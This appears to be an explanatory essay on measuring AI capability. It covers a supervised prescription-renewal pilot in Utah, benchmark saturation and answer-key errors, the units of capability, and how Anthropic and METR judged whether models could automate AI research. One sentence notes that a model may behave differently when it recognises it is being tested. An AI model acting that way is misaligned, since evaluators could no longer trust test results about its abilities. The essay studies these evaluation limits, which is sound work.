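A regulator can also let an AI system start work under supervision and watch the results. In January 2026, Utah announced a 12-month pilot in which Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions (Deseret News, 2026). The company said the system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, but the state didn't rely on that figure alone.

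According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, and the system refers complex cases to clinicians. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10% of prescriptions.

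Such reviews are good at finding common errors. If a share $p$ of prescriptions is unsafe and reviewers recognise every unsafe one, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ patients is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Unsafe prescriptions | Chance of finding one in the first 250 | Chance of finding one in the first 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 12% |

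A clean record for 1,250 patients would therefore rule out an error rate much above 0.24%, but a rarer error could still harm many people if tens of thousands used the service. The random checks can also catch a sudden rise in the error rate, for example after a software update. If the system issued 200 renewals a week (an invented number), reviewers would check about 20 of them. They would have an 88% chance of seeing an error in the first week if the error rate jumped to 10%, but only an 18% chance if it rose to 1%.

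Reviewers may also miss errors that don't appear in the record. If a patient leaves out an important symptom and the AI doesn't ask about it, the prescription can look sensible to a physician who reads only their exchange. Many conversations in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots went wrong this way. If a patient has a bad reaction weeks later, reviewers will learn of it only if someone follows up. Utah will judge the Doctronic pilot partly on safety outcomes and whether patients keep taking their medicine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. Without a similar group of patients who see a doctor, those results can't show whether the AI does better or worse than doctors.

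Unlike an exam, the scheme tests the actual product on the patients it will serve, and the testing continues after the product changes. The law partner could use the same stages for research memos and would have one advantage over Utah's physicians, because a reviewing lawyer can look up every case a memo cites.

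## Testing systems at or above expert level

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which probably explains part of the rise. The exam's makers have also released a refined version with 1,000 questions, but Artificial Analysis reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on it.

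If scores keep rising, the exam will reach *saturation*, the point at which the best systems all score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. Tests saturate quickly partly because most cover a narrow range of difficulty. On Epoch AI's fitted curve for ARC-AGI, a model's score rises from 10% to 90% with a gain of about 21 points on the capabilities index. That is roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out just over a year later.

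Benchmark makers choose such a range because they want to separate current models from each other and from the next few, so a new test starts out close to the models' level (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). Developers may then train on similar problems, and this can raise scores faster than it improves the wider ability.

### What a top score leaves out

A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 questions right on South Korea's university entrance exam. If it had probability $p$ of getting each question right, it would get them all right with probability $p^{74}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.96. We can therefore be fairly confident that it would answer at least 96% of similar questions correctly, but the result doesn't show how it would do on harder ones. Statistical models of capability have the same problem, because when an AI system passes every task,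 a higher ability estimate always fits the data better, which makes the best-fitting estimate infinite.

Mistakes in the answer key make high scores unreliable too. Benchmark makers often make a test hard by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong, which raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. In a hypothetical example, the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 draft questions. Current models answer 90% of the other 970 correctly and never match the key on those 30. The makers discard the 873 questions that models got right, leaving 97 with a correct key and 30 with a wrong one. A system that answered every remaining question correctly would score only about 76%.

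A score above that ceiling wouldn't show greater ability, because a model can match a wrong answer in the key only by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's writer, or by having seen the key.

A model may also know more than the expert whose answers are used as the key. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the model 98%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will score only about 88% against the key, while a less accurate model that gave the same answers as the expert would score 100%.

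Expert graders who read the whole answer can do better than a fixed answer key, but only if they can follow the reasoning. When a chess program wins after playing a move that grandmasters thought was a blunder, the game shows who was right, but a legal memo rarely gets such a test. A law partner grading the memo can look up an obscure statute that the model cites. But if the model recommends settling because of a pattern across hundreds of earlier cases, the partner may not have time to check the pattern and may prefer a more familiar argument.

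Blind comparisons also can't show how much better the model's work is. If a model won every comparison on GDPval, its work could be slightly better than the experts' or far better. Suppose the model's real advantage in quality is $\delta$, and the random error in a grader's comparison has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The model then wins with probability

$$P(\text{win})=\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

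where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A win rate of 84% means that the advantage is as large as the typical grading error, and 99.9% means that it is about three times as large. With very precise graders, even that could be a small difference. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, one of whom is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose the better one, while an employer who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random.

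### The cost of harder tasks

Benchmark makers can respond to saturation by writing harder tasks, but timing people on long tasks is expensive. In 2024 many academics were shocked that GPQA, the graduate-level science test, had cost about $100,000. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, with two human attempts per task:

$$50\times 32\times 2 = 3{,}200\text{ hours}$$

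That is more than the 2,529 hours METR spent on its original 170 tasks. A published estimate puts the cost of these human attempts alone at over a million dollars, or more than $310 an hour. The true cost could be about twice as high, because METR uses only successful attempts, and barely half succeeded in one of its main groups of tasks. If attempts succeeded at that rate and failures took as long as successes, METR would need to pay for about 6,200 hours.

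The new tasks wouldn't stay hard for long. Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so the best models might already pass nearly half of the 32-hour tasks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, tasks would have to take 128 hours to be equally hard seven months later. Having people successfully complete fifty such tasks twice each would take 12,800 hours of work and cost at least $4 million. Each person would spend more than three working weeks on a single task.

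### Why capability has no equal units

Even with unlimited money, it would be hard to say how fast models were improving. Lewis argues that nobody has a scale on which each unit is the same increase in capability, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. A test can show that one model is probably better than another without showing how much better. For example, someone who gets six out of ten questions right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

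According to Lewis, a capability score must accurately measure some quantity, and that quantity must correspond closely to what we care about. Running times meet both conditions, since someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Skill at football is harder to measure, because we can measure how fast a player runs, but running twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as good a footballer.

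The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark scores. On the usual S-shaped curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is a gain of one unit, and going from 50% to 88% is a gain of two. On a straight line, the second gain would be only about 1.7 times the first. Lewis notes that the index's developers tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, and that it fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did. The choice of curve has little effect on the overall results. Changes in the benchmarks matter more, because a sudden rise in the index could come from better models or from new tests that happen to suit them.

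Time horizons have real units, but treating them as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. The logarithm gives a less dramatic picture, as this invented series shows:

| Year | Time horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
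|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | – | – |
| Second | 4 hours | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 16 hours | 12 | 2 |

Progress quadruples if we count hours and stays constant if we count doublings. Lewis prefers to count doublings, which is a logarithmic scale, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. But this is a judgment about interpretation that the data don't settle.

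According to Lewis, Epoch AI holds that equal steps on its index represent roughly equal steps in capability, or at least in how impressive a model seems. An early version of the index doesn't fit that well. It made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the earlier step had impressed many people more. Epoch AI suggested that this might be due to sparse data on older models, or to the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the change feel gradual.

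A better reply is that two different measures, the index and METR's time horizons, both show progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis answers that both may have been distorted in the same way. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply on average as earlier ones, and many test the step-by-step reasoning that new models were good at. METR's set also combines very short tasks with longer ones, and models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about that time. Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, since real acceleration would produce a similar pattern.

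Better theory might also solve the problem eventually. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings, and scientists reached a proper temperature scale by repeatedly improving their instruments and their theory. Lewis accepts that the same could happen with AI, but points out that capability has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water.

The argument seems right about claims such as "twice as capable", but it weakens predictions about particular tasks much less. If METR's trend implies that models will complete half of its month-long software tasks by September 2027, researchers can check by giving models such tasks, without any unit of capability. The law partner doesn't need a unit either to choose the model that writes the best memos. Equal units do matter for judging whether progress has accelerated, and some safety decisions now depend on that judgment.

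### Low scores as evidence of safety

AI developers have used low test scores to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic ties its precautions to such abilities. One threshold for its stricter fourth safety level, ASL-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and that an AI system with dangerous goals could use it to cause a catastrophe.

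While models failed at short research tasks, Anthropic could easily conclude that they couldn't replace a researcher, because that job requires at least the ability to do an afternoon's programming. But success at short tasks doesn't show that a model can replace one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the ability. A model that has it passes the tests 99% of the time, and by now a model that lacks it passes 90% of the time. A failure lowers the probability to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to 11%. After a pass, the developer has lost its best reason for confidence that the model lacks the ability, even though the pass is not evidence of serious danger. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

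This problem became acute in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, so they "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the fourth level. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* describes a task on which the model, with an experimental scaffold, achieved a 427-fold speed-up. The threshold for that task was 100-fold, and Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up.

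### Asking the staff

Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey.

The most serious problem was that the lowest probability employees could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought there was a 1% chance would give the same answer as someone who thought there was a 45% chance. A company deciding whether it faces a catastrophic risk needs to know which of them is right.

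Five of the 16 employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in this way with employees who had given the reassuring answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing response as a no.

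The wording may have influenced the answers too. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the fourth level in or out, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. If a tenth of the company's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time.

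METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons: its own test results for Opus 4.6, and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It also questioned the threshold, because research could speed up enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher. This could happen if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

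The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process for deciding had broken down. He added that other companies' processes were worse.

By August the discussion had moved from replacing a researcher to speeding up research. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the company's report was less definite, giving a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

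No available method can distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2.03, so it makes little sense for a safety decision to depend on whether the estimate is above or below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

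### METR's assessment at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure the speed-up from inside Anthropic, with what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks on the work. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

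Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis of the index | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
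| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Lewis's argument matters here because METR can say that progress has doubled only by assuming that a point on the index meant the same amount of progress in 2024 as in 2026. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficulty was assumed to be distributed across tasks, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean Anthropic's pace has hardly changed, while 2.9 would mean it is making nearly three years of its earlier progress in one. METR also had evidence that doesn't depend on the index, but most of it is secret.

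METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the increase can simply be divided up, Anthropic would have improved its models 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. One researcher told the team that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main factor.

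METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to reveal where redactions affected its conclusions, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

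Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits. The finding is better evidence than the survey of 16 employees, because METR controlled its own methods and could compare what people told it with internal records. But outsiders can't check the finding, and it concerns tasks with clear answers. Neither the survey nor the assessment shows how quickly AI is improving at deciding which research is worth doing.

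### Unsolved problems

Researchers can avoid depending on experts' answers by giving models problems that nobody has solved. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The FrontierMath benchmark includes a set of open problems, and the First Proof project collects research problems and gives them to AI systems.

AI has already solved many such problems. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, said about 45% of the papers had checkable proof code. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. A proof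 checker would catch a mistake like that if the whole argument were written in its language.

A proof of an open problem, checked in Lean, is very strong evidence that the model can do something no expert had done. Checking the proof requires no answer key, and the model can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist. But someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, because Lean checks only the proof.

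The success rate is much harder to interpret. Some problems are open because generations of mathematicians failed to solve them, and others because hardly anyone tried, so a rate of 9% on one collection can't be compared with 9% on another, or with a human score. Each problem also works as a fresh test only once, since later models may have trained on the solution. Researchers can get around this by giving several models the same new problems at the same time.

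Failure on open problems does little to rule out a dangerous ability, because a model that fails at something no person has done may still be as good as the best experts. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about how well a model does work that a computer can't check, such as writing a memo that gives a client good advice.

### Efficiency compared with experts

TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn introduced in October 2026, measures how efficiently a model does AI research, using eight open-ended tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a coding agent runs the experiments. Using the same agent for every model separates the choice of experiments from programming skill, which other tests already measure.

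Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, needing about 43 hours of computing where the best expert needed 100. The best model's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That trend implies that the best model was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts in December and matched them around midsummer.

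This ratio can keep rising after models surpass the experts because it isn't capped at 100%, as a percentage of correct answers is. It also tests part of the judgment that METR's assessment could not measure well. Most of the cost is in the human attempts, which researchers can reuse for each new model.

Unlike computing power, research ability still has no equal units of measurement. Lewis points out that a model that can be trained to the same result with a tenth of the computing power isn't necessarily ten times as capable when trained with the full amount. Opus 5.5 might reach an ordinary result with far fewer experiments and still never have the idea behind an important one. Eight tasks are also a small sample, and a larger group of experts might have produced better attempts for comparison.

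In all eight tasks, someone had already decided what to investigate. An employer who wanted to replace a researcher would also need to know whether the model chooses worthwhile questions, which may take months or years to find out.

### Longer projects

Longer projects test whether a model can keep a plan on track, detect that an early decision was wrong, and produce something that works as a whole. They also leave more room for scores to improve. But each project costs more, so researchers can afford fewer of them, which makes the results less precise. If a model succeeds on seven of ten projects, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

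Grading also becomes harder. A reviewer can read every line of a ten-page memo but not every line of a program that an agent has worked on for a month. As work gets longer, graders have to rely more on samples and automatic checks, which can miss a serious fault. AI judges could read everything, but they have graded the newest models' freelance projects too leniently.

A company can reduce the cost of a test by using a project it needs anyway. It doesn't have to pay someone to invent the task, and the people who depend on the result will find out whether it works. The law partner could let a model prepare a real case file alongside the usual team. But nobody else can repeat the test, and unless a second team does the same project, the firm won't know how well people would have done.

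### Effects inside organisations

A company can measure how much its own output changes when people use a model, instead of testing the model separately. Anthropic has published several such figures, and they vary widely.

| What was measured at Anthropic | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|
| Staff estimates of productivity with Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.3 to 8 times, average 2.5 |
| Staff survey about Claude Mythos | 4 times |
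| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Informal staff polls about their own work, October 2026 | 12 times |
| METR's estimate of how fast models improve, October 2026 | About 2 times |

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Economists can make a rough adjustment for the time that researchers spend on other work. If coding took a share $\beta$ of a researcher's time before AI, and code output has since grown by a factor $M$, a simple model of production gives

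$$\text{speed-up}=M^{\beta}$$

With $M=8$, researchers get 2.8 times as much done if they spend half their time on coding, and 1.7 times as much if they spend a quarter. Both results assume that the new code is as useful as the old. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the 2.8 falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them can be wrong. In METR's early trial, programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict interpretation: the company would have to gain as much from AI as it would if, without AI, every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The author thought a gain this large was very unlikely.

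The different figures could all be accurate, since faster programming doesn't shorten the time a model takes to train. The most relevant figure for a safety decision is how fast the company's models are improving, which is also the hardest to measure.

Measurements of a model's effects inside an organisation reflect the context, checking and delays that benchmarks leave out, and they have no maximum score. But these effects appear only after people have started using the model, so they can't show in advance that it is safe to use. In its review of the February report, METR recommended that Anthropic also track earlier signs, such as how much less computing power its methods need over time. Anthropic's November redactions included its estimates of this kind of progress.
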